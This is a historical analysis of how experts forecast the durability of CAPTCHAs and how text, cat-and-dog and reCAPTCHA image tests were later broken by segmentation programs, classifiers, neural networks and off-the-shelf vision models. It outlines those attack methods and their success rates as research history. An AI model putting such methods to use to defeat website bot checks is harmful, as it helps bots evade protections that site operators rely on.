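Mori and Malik's work comes close to the useful AI research that the Carnegie Mellon group had hoped its puzzles would prompt. On their project page, Mori and Malik liken finding the letters T, A, M and E and joining them into "TAME" to finding hands, feet, elbows and faces and joining them into a person. They had used the same basic ideas to find people in photographs, and they say dealing with Gimpy's clutter helped them understand how to recognise objects in general. Moy and colleagues applied their patch method to fingerprints.

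Mori and Malik valued Gimpy as a hard test with an endless supply of images, but the CAPTCHA did not produce the central idea. Shape contexts existed before they turned to it.

Malik's complaint that a simple change to a puzzle would defeat a dedicated program was half right. The general method carried over from EZ-Gimpy to full Gimpy, though with a new program built around it. But Baird and Luk reported in *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs*, a 2003 workshop paper, that the attack could not break BaffleText, the puzzle Baird and Chew designed next. BaffleText used pronounceable nonsense words such as "brience" and covered or cut away parts of the letters with circles, squares and ellipses. The nonsense words were probably part of the reason the attack failed, because the letter-based program relied on a dictionary to discard most of its guesses.

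Baird and Luk believed that BaffleText had the strongest defences of any CAPTCHA, but they asked, as Baird had the year before, how anyone could verify such a claim. This time they had a partial answer, which was to put the test on a public website and invite people to attack it. This was a better check than running three OCR products, as long as someone skilled tried to break the test.

### Why the two forecasts differed

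Malik's forecast for EZ-Gimpy came true within five months. Baird's forecast for PessimalPrint has no clear result, so we can't say which method of forecasting was better, but we can compare the evidence each man used.

Baird was extending a real trend, but forty years of slow progress in reading office documents is weak evidence about what happens when a good laboratory sets out to break one particular puzzle whose source code is public. Companies built OCR programs to get through ordinary documents quickly, and few people had any reason to spend a minute of computing time on one mangled word. After the break, Malik told Robinson that text recognition could become much more powerful once researchers dropped the demand for speed. Baird and Popat themselves observed that all the research they knew of in their field concerned settings without an adversary.

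Baird's warning in April 2002 had the same flaw. The four qualities he listed are what a customer wants from an OCR product. Mori and Malik's program was automatic and accurate, and it broke one test even though it at first needed about a minute per image and handled only that test's images. A spammer can run a slow program on many machines, and the program only has to read the kinds of images that Yahoo uses.

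Baird had a stronger case when he said that such programs are harder to write than they look to people who haven't tried. Mori and Malik were specialists who already had a suitable method, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary spammer could have done the same in 2002. A website owner who cared only about ordinary spammers might reasonably have found Baird's view more useful.

Von Ahn and colleagues pointed to another trend that could have been extended. They used chess to argue that most AI problems are eventually solved once they are stated precisely and publicised. Anyone who had classed EZ-Gimpy as one of those problems, instead of as an OCR problem, would have expected it to be broken, though without knowing when. So the mistake was arguably choosing the wrong trend, rather than relying on a trend at all.

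Malik knew that he had a method that might work, which he could not have learned from any trend. Asking someone in that position is an excellent way to learn about the next year. But it would be odd to give him full credit for foresight, because he did much of the work that made his forecast come true. His remark about full Gimpy is more instructive. The test was broken about five months after he said "I don't know how", which readers could naturally have taken as a sign that it was safe for some time. His "yet" suggests that he expected a solution, but even he, the best-placed expert, did not say that it was so near.

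It is still unclear whether he ranked the tests correctly. Crissey reported in December 2002 that Ari Juels of RSA Security had written a program that passed AltaVista's test, supposedly the weakest, once in every 500 tries. That is 0.2%, compared with more than 80% for EZ-Gimpy. Juels argued that 0.2% was plenty for a program that could try 10,000 times a second, so he may have had little reason to improve it. AltaVista's test also used random characters, so looking words up in a dictionary would not have helped. To test the ranking properly, someone would have had to put the same effort into breaking both CAPTCHAs.

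### The missing result for PessimalPrint

Nobody seems to have published an attack on PessimalPrint, so the claim that it would last "for many years" may never have been tested. Its lifetime is censored, in the sense used in the previous section, and we can learn very little from it because we don't know whether anyone competent tried to break it.

A determined team would probably have beaten PessimalPrint by 2004, mainly because its word list was so short, but this is a guess, since nobody ran the experiment. The method that Moy and colleagues used on EZ-Gimpy compares an image with every word on the list, and PessimalPrint had 70 words where EZ-Gimpy had 561, which should have made it an easier target. But PessimalPrint broke up the edges of letters, on which shape contexts depend, and Mori and Malik's attack had failed on BaffleText, which also damaged the letters. The many years without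 a known break don't count as a success for the designers, because the same thing would have happened if the test had been weak and nobody had cared to attack it.

### What Malik predicted next

In November 2002 Blum and von Ahn were confident that they could design something better than Gimpy. Malik told Robinson that it would not be easy to make a character-based CAPTCHA that would last long. He said that humans have a general ability to recognise objects, while OCR programs had so far dealt with recognition only in a limited way, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

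Malik was largely right that a lasting test would be hard to make. By 2005 the Microsoft team's simple attacks were getting through Google's and Ticketmaster's tests often enough to matter. The survey *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021) records that in 2008 Yan and El Ahmad broke tests used by Microsoft, Google and Yahoo, including some designed specifically to stop programs from separating the letters. The main evidence against him is reCAPTCHA, which resisted Bursztein and colleagues' program in 2011. But he had said only that a lasting test would be hard to make, and it is consistent with that for one test to have lasted some years while many others were broken. The forecast's weakness is the phrase "for long". The forecast did well if that means ten years, but it is doubtful if it means two, because some text tests went longer than two years without a published break.

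The journalist Simson Garfinkel (2003) made a related prediction in *Technology Review*. He expected that CAPTCHAs would have to get harder as computers got faster and recognition improved, and that people would spend a significant part of each working day proving to machines that they were human. The tests did get harder, as he predicted, but making them harder eventually stopped working. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) describes traditional CAPTCHAs as obsolete now that language models can handle images and sound.

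Malik also thought in November 2002 that the hardest CAPTCHA for a computer would show several images that look nothing alike but share an idea that one word can express. His example was a photograph of a woman, a Picasso-style painting of a woman, and a discarded evening gown and shoes. People draw on years of learning to solve such a puzzle, and he expected a program that could match them to be "a long time coming".

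Baird and Popat had taken nearly the opposite view that summer. They thought it premature to assume that machines would find degraded text much easier to recognize than objects in natural scenes, since nobody could yet explain how people read such text. They also preferred text because a word has one correct spelling, while a picture may have several reasonable labels.

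## Distorted text, 2004 to 2017: the bet on crowded letters and how it was lost

Baird and Popat had expected machines to stay bad at reading degraded text. By 2004 machines were no longer bad at reading single degraded letters, so CAPTCHA designers bet on a different part of the task. They divided reading a warped word into two steps: finding where each character is, called *segmentation*, and then recognising it.

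In 2004 two Microsoft researchers, Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, measured the steps separately. ("Human interactive proof" was Microsoft's usual name for a CAPTCHA.) They wrote a simple routine for each of six tests to find the characters. To name them, they trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise shapes from labelled examples. They then estimated how often a complete attack would pass:

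pass rate ≈ *s* × *r*ⁿ

Here *s* is the share of challenges in which the routine found all the characters, *r* is the share of characters that the network named correctly, and *n* is the number of characters.

| Test | Challenges segmented (*s*) | Characters recognised (*r*) | Average length (*n*) | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
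| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.2 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

The network recognised most characters on every test, but the program's success rate at separating the letters ranged from 10% to 95%. Google's letters often touched, which was enough to stop a simple routine from separating them. If the program had found every letter in Google's images, the same network would have passed about 48% of the time instead of 4.9%.

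A follow-up study, *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), compared the network with 44 employees of a large software company at identifying single characters under seven kinds of distortion and clutter. The network matched or beat the employees on all seven. With a rippling distortion called local warp, people did badly at the two highest of four levels, while the network still got over 96% right at the highest.

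The network had an advantage because it had trained on 90,000 characters, all in one typeface and with exactly the distortion it would be tested on. But an attacker can train a program the same way, so this was the right comparison for a CAPTCHA designer to make.

### The new forecast

The Microsoft team concluded that designers should make characters hard to find. Chellapilla and colleagues wrote that "segmentation based reading challenges are the future for building stronger human-friendly HIPs". In a companion paper, the team called such tests "extremely difficult and expensive for computers to solve". They gave no date, but the forecast can be checked against their goal of letting scripts through no more than 0.01% of the time.

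They gave three reasons for thinking segmentation was hard. A program has to try recognising a character at many positions, which takes a lot of computing. It also has to reject shapes that aren't characters, and there are far too many of these to collect examples of them all. Finally, it has to pick the real characters from many possible combinations. If it finds 20 candidates and only eight are real, a random choice of eight is right one time in 125,970.

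In the team's own new images, the network detected between one and four false characters for every real one. An attacker who chose eight candidates at random would succeed between once in 12,870 tries and once in about 10.5 million, which meets the 0.01% goal even in the easiest case. But a sensible attacker would not choose at random, and Chellapilla and Simard themselves described a better method, in which the attacker runs the recogniser at every position, scores each combination of candidates from left to right, and submits the best one. They had no results for it yet.

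They had described, in outline, the kind of program that would defeat crowded letters ten years later. In their 2005 papers they noted that a program need not solve the two steps separately, and in one of them they added that people very likely solve both at once. Whether the forecast held therefore depended on an attack they had thought of but not tried.

The evidence about people was also weaker than it looked. Chellapilla and colleagues gave 38 people ten images of each of two new designs, and reported that they read about 91% of single characters correctly in one design and 89% in the other. But a visitor has to get all eight characters right. If errors were independent, people would pass only about 47% and 39% of the time, far below the team's goal of 90%. The true rates were probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the worst images, but the study doesn't show that people could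 pass these tests comfortably.

### Microsoft's arcs

From spring 2004, people signing up for Microsoft's email service Hotmail saw a test similar to the first of those designs. It showed eight characters among stray arcs about as thick as the characters' strokes. The designers expected programs to mistake the arcs for characters, and thought a simple change of font or arc would force an attacker to do extensive work.

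In the summer of 2007, Yan and El Ahmad at Newcastle University beat Microsoft's CAPTCHA without using a recogniser to tell arcs from letters. Their attack, described in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, relied on simpler differences. The arcs tended to lie near the top or bottom of the image, contained few pixels and never formed closed loops like those in an A or an 8. There were always eight characters, so the program could also check whether it had removed enough arcs and whether any letters were still joined.

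They designed the attack on 100 images and tested it on 500 others. It segmented 92% of those in about 80 milliseconds each. For the recognition step, which they didn't build, they relied on Microsoft's finding that a network could recognize at least 95% of such characters. That gives an estimated success rate of 0.92 × 0.95⁸, or about 61%, roughly 6,000 times the designers' limit. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the test would have failed every threshold in use.

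The lag was a little over three years, counting from the first version with this kind of defence. Microsoft kept adjusting the test, so the version that was broken may have been newer. Yan and El Ahmad told Microsoft about the attack in September 2007 and, at its request, kept it confidential until April 2008. In January 2008, a website that rated CAPTCHAs by how easily programs could solve them still listed Microsoft's as very good and difficult to break.

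Spammers may have had a method of their own by then. In February 2008 a security firm analysed a bot that was opening Microsoft email accounts with a success rate of 30% to 35%. The bot sent the CAPTCHA images to a remote server to be solved, but Yan and El Ahmad point out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the server ran a program or passed the images to low-paid people.

The designers had tested their arcs only against existing segmentation attacks, so their evidence had the same weakness as PessimalPrint's trial on three OCR products.

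### Crowding the letters together

Yan and El Ahmad did not think their attack had refuted the segmentation principle. They distinguished three ways of applying it. Microsoft added false characters, Yahoo drew lines through the text, and Google pushed the letters together. A variant of their attack segmented 77% of the Yahoo images tested, for an estimated pass rate of about 60%. It segmented only 12 of 100 Google images, for an estimated pass rate of 8.7%, and they noted that closing the remaining gaps between letters would stop the attack completely.

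They therefore forecast that crowding, which seemed to them the most promising defence, would become "more robust and user friendly" as designers learned from earlier failures. They also doubted that any single segmentation attack could work on all text CAPTCHAs, because there were hundreds of designs.

Early attempts at crowding went badly. In March 2008, Yahoo introduced a crowded test that varied the number of characters. But the width of the text revealed that number, and Yan and El Ahmad estimated that a program could pass 25.9% of the time. The file-storage site Megaupload tried a new way of preventing segmentation, but El Ahmad, Yan and Marshall segmented 78% of its images in *The robustness of a new CAPTCHA*.

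The results for crowding were more mixed in the 2011 Stanford survey. Bursztein and colleagues collected 11,000 images from each of 15 deployed tests and had people label them. Their program broke 13 of the tests, including three that ran letters together, used by eBay, Baidu and Megaupload. They described these as the first successful attacks on that defence. Baidu's test held up best of the three; the program solved between 1% and 10% of its images.

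The program failed completely against Google's test and reCAPTCHA, both of which crowded their letters. In October 2011 a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that crowding worked if designers did it carefully. The survey's design advice supported this conclusion. It included measures such as varying the number and size of the characters, and a warning against relying on segmentation alone, because mistakes elsewhere in the design could reveal the letters' positions.

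### Recognising before cutting

In 2014, *The End is Nigh*, by Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, gave a full trial to the method that Microsoft had sketched in 2004. Suppose a crowded word begins with a shape that could be "d" or "cl". Older programs had to decide whether to cut the shape in two before trying to recognise the pieces. The new solver kept both possibilities open and used the recogniser's results to help choose between them.

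The program first marked every possible cut suggested by the outline of the text. It then built a network of all the slices that were neither too narrow nor too wide to be a character, so that each path from left to right was one possible reading of the word. The recogniser scored every slice, and the program chose the answer by a vote across the paths, weighted by confidence. Most of the slices were not real characters, so a person corrected some of the program's mistakes during training to teach it to tell which were.

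Trying everything took a lot of computing time, as the Microsoft team had warned. An early version could take nine hours on a 12-letter puzzle, until the researchers found shortcuts. They dealt with lines drawn through the text by teaching the recogniser to treat a piece of line as another character. On Baidu's 2011 test, this raised the success rate from 8.8% to 17.3%, before any corrections by a person.

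The solver beat every deployed test that the team tried, with the same settings throughout. Five of those tests, in the versions of 2011 where the design had changed since, also appear in the earlier survey:

| Test | Program of 2011 | Solver of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | about 25% | 28% |
| eBay | 25% to 49% | 51% |
| CNN | 10% to 24% | 51% |
| Baidu | 1% to 10% | 39% |
| reCAPTCHA | resisted | 23% or 33% |

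The paper gives two success rates for reCAPTCHA, 33.34% in its abstract and 22.67% in its introduction, both well above the service's own 5% rule. The lowest rate was 5.33%, against Yahoo's test.

By these figures, the general solver succeeded against reCAPTCHA about three years after the Stanford program failed. The lag for that version is shorter if we count specialised attacks, because Bursztein and colleagues cite another team's hand-built program that had already been very effective against it. The 2014 program was new because it could handle many designs without anyone rewriting it.

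Yan and El Ahmad's doubt about a universal attack had lasted about six years. Yan then helped to refute it as a co-author of *A simple generic attack on text captchas* (2016), which reports success rates of 5% to 77% on tests from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Amazon and others. Neither program covers all text CAPTCHAs, so the original wording is still defensible, but the two programs undercut its practical point, which was that designers could stay ahead by varying the design. The page for the 2011 survey on Bursztein's website now carries a warning that the survey's attacks and design guidelines are both obsolete.

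### Reading the whole image at once

By the time the 2014 solver appeared, researchers at Google had already done much better with a neural network that didn't cut the image into separate characters. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues built it to read house numbers in street photographs and described it in December 2013 in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. One part of the network estimated the number of digits, and other parts each identified the digit in one position, all using the same analysis of the whole image. The network correctly read over 96% of the complete house numbers in a public test set.

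The team then trained the same kind of network on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA's distorted text, and it reached 99.8% accuracy. People had passed about 72% to 75% of an earlier mix of reCAPTCHA's challenges. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to conclude that machines were very probably better than people at this test by the end of 2013.

Google owned reCAPTCHA, so its researchers had an unusual supply of training images. An outside attacker might have needed far longer to get the same result, so the date is better evidence of what machines could do than of what spammers were doing. The result also shows how misleading it was to treat segmentation as a necessary step. The Microsoft team had used convolutional networks in 2004, but only to recognize characters that another program had already found.

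### The claim of 2013

In October 2013, two months before Google's result, the Californian start-up Vicarious announced that its software could solve text CAPTCHAs, including reCAPTCHA, up to 90% of the time, but it didn't publish a paper. Luis von Ahn, who had also helped to invent reCAPTCHA, told the press that he found it hard to be impressed because he saw such claims every few months. Bursztein and colleagues, probably referring to the same announcement, complained of similar results that lacked the technical details needed to reproduce them.

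Anyone who doubts a claimed break is forecasting that the test will survive closer examination. Von Ahn had a base rate, since many people had claimed to beat CAPTCHAs and websites had kept using them. But that base rate concerned how much such claims mattered in practice. Most published attacks on text CAPTCHAs had been real, and by 2013 they covered nearly every popular design. Von Ahn may have believed Vicarious and merely thought the news unimportant. Anyone who took his remark to mean that machines still couldn't read reCAPTCHA's text was wrong within about two months.

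Vicarious published the details four years later in *Science*. *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency and breaks text-based CAPTCHAs* (2017), by George, Lehrach and colleagues, reported success rates of 66.6% on reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo and 57.1% on PayPal. These rates are lower than the 90% Vicarious had announced, but far above any threshold for calling a CAPTCHA broken. The sceptics were right to wait for the details before believing the 90% figure, but the main claim, that Vicarious could break text CAPTCHAs, was true.

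The paper's main contribution was a program that learned from very little data. Vicarious's program learned the shapes of letters from a few clean examples of each and worked out which outline belonged to which letter where they overlapped. The researchers also trained a conventional deep network on more than two million CAPTCHA images. Its accuracy was about 90% at first, higher than their own program's, but fell below 40% when they moved the letters slightly further apart, a change that makes the text easier for people to read. A network could therefore far exceed the accuracy needed to break a CAPTCHA on one test without having learned to read distorted text in general.

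### How far distortion can rise

Once programs can pass a test, its designer can distort the text more, but at some point people fail too. Chellapilla and colleagues used the term "sweet spot" for the range of distortion in which people pass and programs don't. They predicted that it would shrink, because computers and attackers would improve while people were unlikely to get better at reading. They also warned that it might not exist.

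People had already lost their advantage over computers at recognizing single characters. In experiments with whole words, people coped with local warp up to level 45 of 90 and did very badly from level 70, whereas the network still recognized more than 96% of single characters at level 80. Increasing the warp would have locked people out before it stopped the program. Thick lines across the letters did stop the network, but they covered so much of each letter that people couldn't read it either.

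Crowding has a stricter limit, because it can destroy information a reader needs. When letters touch, "cl" can look exactly like "d", and "rn" like "m". Yan and El Ahmad judged that about 6% of Google's challenges in 2007 contained such ambiguous pairs, as did about 10% of those in Yahoo's crowded test of 2008. If one challenge in ten is impossible to solve, even a perfect reader passes only 90% of the time. That alone uses up all the errors allowed by Microsoft's goal, leaving no room for typing mistakes.

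By then, Google's designers were trying to make text CAPTCHAs easier for people. *Easy Does It* (2014), by Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues, reports an online study in which more than 27,000 people evaluated text CAPTCHAs. The team used the results to design two new tests for Google that were as easy for people as possible. Once a network could read the hardest text almost perfectly, more distortion would have made the tests harder for visitors without keeping such a network out.

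### Steady progress or jumps?

Pass rates on reCAPTCHA suggest that progress came in jumps. The best general program went from failure in October 2011 to 23% or 33% in 2014, and Google's specially trained network reached 99.8% in between. But when a test requires every character to be right, steady progress in recognising characters can look like years of failure followed by sudden success. On an eight-character test, a program that recognises 50% of characters passes about 0.4% of the time, one that recognises 70% passes 6%, and one that recognises 90% passes 43%.

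This effect explains less of the history than one might expect, because programs could already recognize single characters well in 2004. Segmentation held them back, and it improved mostly when researchers changed the method. As long as attackers wrote a separate routine for each test, a designer could force them to revise it by moving a line or closing a gap. The comparison between 2011 and 2014 fits this. The new solver beat the old approach by only a few percentage points on Wikipedia's test, where the old approach already did fairly well, but by at least 28 points on Baidu's.

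Extrapolating from pass rates would therefore have been a poor way to forecast the end of distorted text. Better evidence was available from 2004, when the Microsoft team showed that recognition was nearly solved and described a way to use it for segmentation. This didn't indicate when distorted text would fail, but it was a good reason to doubt that crowded letters could keep programs out for long once somebody had enough computing power to try every way of separating them.

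## Photographs and sound: the cat-and-dog forecast and the image grids

By 2007 some designers had stopped making text harder to read and turned to photographs. Microsoft's Asirra showed twelve pictures of cats and dogs and asked the visitor to pick out the cats. Its designers, unlike most before them, published a numerical forecast of how well programs would do.

A program can generate distorted words for a CAPTCHA, but people have to take and label photographs of cats and dogs, because a program that could label them could also pass the test. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) used photographs from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for shelter animals. Shelter volunteers had already sorted about three million photographs by species and were adding nearly 10,000 a day. In return, Asirra put an "adopt me" link under each picture.

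Asirra's security depended on keeping these labels secret, so by the 2003 definition it was not quite a CAPTCHA.

Elson, Howell and Douceur (2009) preferred photographs for two reasons, which they gave in *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets*, a patent application filed in September 2007. They thought general machine vision was a much harder problem than reading text, and that designers could make picture tests easier for people without making them much easier for programs. In June 2007, Douceur had called the task "wildly hard" for software.

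### The 60% forecast

The team consulted computer vision experts and wrote that it would be difficult to tell Asirra's cats from its dogs with better than 60% accuracy without a significant advance in the field. Random guessing would get 50%. A later contest page, reproduced on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, calls the consultation an "informal poll". There seems to be no record of how many experts took part or how confident they were.

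This was still a much better forecast than "for a very long time". It named a task, a collection of images and a level of accuracy, so anyone with a program could check it. It gave a condition instead of a date, and a forecaster could at least argue about whether a given program counted as a significant advance.

The forecast rested on two pieces of evidence. In the 2006 PASCAL challenge, a contest for programs that identify the kinds of object in a photograph, the entrants often confused cats with dogs. A classifier that sorted the pictures by colour was also right only 56.9% of the time.

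### What "1 in 54,000" assumes

In their abstract, Elson and colleagues said they expected computers to have "no better than a 1/54,000 chance" of solving Asirra, barring a major advance in machine vision. But a program that classifies 60% of photographs correctly would get all twelve right with probability 0.6¹², or about 1 in 459. That is more than 100 times the chance given in the abstract.

Two extra rules that the team designed for Asirra seem to account for the difference. The first is partial credit. A visitor who gets eleven of the twelve photographs right doesn't pass, but passes if the next attempt also has at most one mistake. Microsoft's *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit*, the patent on this rule, models it with three probabilities. Let α be the chance of getting all twelve right, β the chance of getting exactly eleven right, and γ = α + β. The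 average number of attempts per pass then works out as

*N* = (1 + β) / (α + βγ).

At 60% per photograph, this gives about 404 attempts. The rule therefore helps a weak program a little, since it would otherwise need 459.

The second rule works like a prepaid card. Each internet address starts with a stock of tokens, and every answer costs at least one. A correct answer earns back a fixed number, *R*. Once the tokens run out, the site treats a correct answer as wrong, though it still hands over the *R* tokens, so the visitor has to answer correctly again before they are gone. People rarely notice this. A program that passes once in *N* attempts has only about an *R*/*N* chance of a second success in time, so it needs roughly

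*N*² / *R*

attempts per pass. Elson and colleagues used *R* = 5 as an example and calculated that random guessing would succeed about once in 3.4 million attempts, instead of once in 4,096.

With *N* = 404 and *R* = 3, the formula gives about 54,400, so the abstract's figure probably assumes 60% accuracy, both rules and a refill of three tokens. The refill of three is an inference from the arithmetic, because the example value of five would give about 1 in 33,000. The 1 in 54,000 figure was calculated from the experts' 60% and added no evidence about machine vision.

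The abstract's figure for people, 99.6%, also depends on the rules. According to the patent, partial credit cut the share of people rejected after two challenges from 2.8% to 0.4%, so 99.6% is the share who passed within two attempts with partial credit. If 2.8% fail both attempts without it, and the attempts are independent, people would pass a single Asirra challenge about 83% of the time, which means getting about 98.5% of individual photographs right.

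### Golle's classifier

On 24 March 2008, five months after Asirra's designers presented their paper, the cryptographer Philippe Golle posted a program that correctly identified the animal as a cat or a dog in 82.7% of the test's photographs. *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) reported that the program passed the full challenge 10.3% of the time. The designers had estimated that a machine-vision attack would pass 0.2% of the time.

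The program measured colours and textures in each photograph rather than looking for ears or whiskers. It passed the measurements to support vector machines, a standard method that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two groups. The training set contained about 13,000 photographs labelled by hand.

The forecast was wrong even with its exception for a significant advance, because Golle used methods that were already common. The experts misjudged what the tools of 2007 could do, rather than failing to foresee new ones.

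Neither piece of evidence behind the 60% figure showed how well a determined attacker could do. The PASCAL entrants had written programs to recognise several kinds of object and had little to gain from separating cats from dogs, so the programs' confusion of the two showed only how general programs did without special effort on that pair. The colour classifier's 56.9% was the result of a first attempt, so it showed only the minimum that was possible. Baird had made a similar mistake in 2002 when he judged PessimalPrint by the performance of commercial OCR products.

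The experts may also have answered a slightly different question from the one that mattered. A vision researcher asked whether a program can tell cats from dogs naturally thinks about recognising animals in any pose and light, but an attacker needs only some measurable difference between the cat and dog photographs in one particular collection. *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* describes an even more extreme case, an attack that needed no advance in image recognition because it used properties of the image files that happened to differ between the two groups. Its inventors called the designers' stated security margin "quite optimistic", and they used the same approach against another picture test, HumanAuth.

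Golle believed that Asirra, with suitable safeguards, still offered an appealing balance between security and convenience. But he recommended against partial credit, and the formula above shows why. At 60% accuracy, partial credit raises a program's pass rate only from 0.22% to 0.25%. At 82.7%, it raises the rate from about 10% to about 15%, because a fairly good program often gets exactly eleven images right.

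Tokens work better, since with a refill of three and no partial credit, Golle's program would pass about once in 30 attempts. That rate meets reCAPTCHA's 5% rule but not the 1% rule, and it is more than a thousand times the rate given in the designers' abstract.

### Why the whole test fell so suddenly

If a program classifies each photograph correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it passes a twelve-photograph challenge with probability *p*¹². Golle's figures closely match this formula.

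| Program | Accuracy per photograph | Chance of getting all twelve right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.02% |
| Colour classifier, 2007 | 56.9% | 0.1% |
| The experts' limit, 2007 | 60% | 0.2% |
| Golle's program, 2008 | 82.7% | 10% |
| A hypothetical program | 90% | 28% |
| Winner of the 2014 contest | 98.9% | 88% |

Raising accuracy per photograph from 50% to 60% hardly changes the pass rate, while raising it from 90% to 98.9% adds about 60 points. One more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.04 points to the pass rate at 60% accuracy, 1.5 points at 82.7%, and more than ten at 98.9%. Another version of Golle's abstract describes a program with 80.6% accuracy that passed 7.5% of challenges, so the gain of about two points per photograph, to 82.7%, raised the pass rate by more than a third.

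As with crowded letters, someone who tracked only how often programs solved whole challenges would have seen no progress for years, and then seen the CAPTCHA suddenly fail. But Asirra's photographs came already separated, so a forecaster should have tracked accuracy on a single picture.

Even accuracy per photograph didn't rise at a constant pace. It went from 56.9% to 82.7% within about a year, mostly because somebody capable made a serious attempt, and the next 16 points took another six years.

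The arithmetic also magnifies mistakes in a forecast. The experts' limit was about 23 percentage points too low, which made the predicted pass rate for twelve photographs nearly 50 times too low, and more than a thousand times too low with the token rule. Designers add such rules to widen the gap between people and programs, which works if the estimate of the program's ability is right. But the figure of 1 in 54,000 rests on an informal poll, so it is far less certain than it looks.

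### The contest of 2014

In autumn 2013 Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, invited people to classify a subset of Asirra's photographs. The organisers still cited Golle's 82.7% accuracy as the state of the art. BigDATAwire (2013) reported that the prize was a $76 donation to an animal charity.

Pierre Sermanet won Kaggle's Dogs vs Cats competition with 98.9% accuracy, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). He used OverFeat, a library for convolutional neural networks that he had written during his doctorate. Microsoft researchers had used the same kind of network to recognise distorted letters ten years earlier. The runner-up seems to have used a convolutional network too.

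At 98.9% accuracy per photograph, a machine would pass a twelve-photograph challenge about 88% of the time. That is slightly higher than the roughly 83% estimated earlier for people on a single plain challenge, so machines had probably reached human parity on Asirra by February 2014. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a different set of photographs and assumes that a person's two attempts are independent, though someone who struggles once may well struggle again.

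Networks like Sermanet's were presumably the kind of significant advance the experts had in mind in 2007, but a program passed the 60% mark about six years before those networks arrived.

### From pets to traffic lights

In 2009 three Google researchers proposed a test of a different visual skill, judging which way up a picture should go. The Register (2009) reported that they thought this was easy for people and surprisingly hard for computers. A script that guessed would still be right one time in 22, so a site would have to ask for three pictures in a row to bring the success rate of guessing below Microsoft's old goal of 0.01%.

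Google's reCAPTCHA was the picture test that spread across the web. From 2014, it showed some visitors a grid and asked them to select every part that matched a word, such as "bicycles". One version has nine separate photographs. Another divides a single photograph into 16 squares, and the visitor has to mark every square that contains part of an object such as a motorcycle.

Google's designers don't seem to have published a forecast as precise as Asirra's. Their design implied that understanding images would be easy for people and hard for programs. That was already doubtful in 2014, because Sermanet's program had sorted cats and dogs almost perfectly that February. But Google relied less on pictures than Microsoft had, because reCAPTCHA also scored visitors in the background and could let trusted ones through without a puzzle.

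The first strong published attack came in 2016. Suphannee Sivakorn and two colleagues used neural networks to label photographs with descriptive words, and their program looked for pictures whose labels matched the word in the question. It solved 70.78% of challenges, taking 19 seconds for each (Sivakorn and Gottlieb 2026, *Robot Visions*). The lag was at most about two years, and the success rate was seven times Golle's.

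A program that describes whole photographs is less useful for finding which squares of one picture a motorcycle covers. Later attackers therefore turned to object detectors, which mark where each object is in an image. Hossen and colleagues describe a solver they built this way in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021).

### What "100%" means

*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported a success rate of 100%, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work, and concluded that "we are now officially in the age beyond captchas".

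Plesner and colleagues' figure measures something different from Sivakorn's 70.78%. They counted a run as a success if the bot eventually got through, and reCAPTCHA often responds to a wrong or suspicious answer with another challenge. When the browser carried a real user's history, the bot needed a median of two challenges and never more than eight. With an empty history, the median was five, and one run took 58. In an earlier configuration, reCAPTCHA had stopped the bot on its 21st run, after about 200 challenges.

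Plesner and colleagues trained a classifier on about 14,000 labelled images of the 13 kinds of object that reCAPTCHA asked about. Its first choice was right 82.4% of the time, which is almost the same as Golle's accuracy but on a harder task, since it had 13 possible answers instead of two. Many of its mistakes also do no harm in practice. If the question is about bicycles, mistaking a car for a bus doesn't change the answer.

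They also compared the bot with a person under the same conditions. The person needed an average of 3.5 challenges per pass and the bot 2.71, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.11). This is weak evidence that the bot matches humans, since they tested only one person, and the number of challenges depends partly on how likely reCAPTCHA rates the visitor to be human. But even if a larger study might find some gap in accuracy, it is hard to see how the test could protect a website from a bot that needed no more challenges than a person did.

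Sivakorn and Gottlieb's 2026 study measured success on single challenges and whole sessions separately. It used two free models that run on an ordinary laptop, without training either on CAPTCHA images. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, chose exactly the right photographs in 58% of the nine-picture challenges. OWLv2, which finds objects in a larger scene, got 43.5% of the divided photographs exactly right. Together, the two models passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions, usually within a minute.

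| Attack | What counted as one attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sivakorn and two colleagues, 2016 | One challenge | 70.78% |
| Plesner and colleagues | A session of as many challenges as it took | 100% |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb, separate photographs | One challenge, exact match | 58% |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb, divided photograph | One challenge, exact match | 43.5% |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb, live sessions | A session of up to 20 challenges | 92.6% |

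Repetition explains much of the difference between challenges and sessions. Asirra required a program to be right twelve times out of twelve, which pushed its pass rate down. A service that offers another challenge after a failure gives the program more chances. If one success is enough, a program that solves a share *p* of challenges gets through within *k* tries with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

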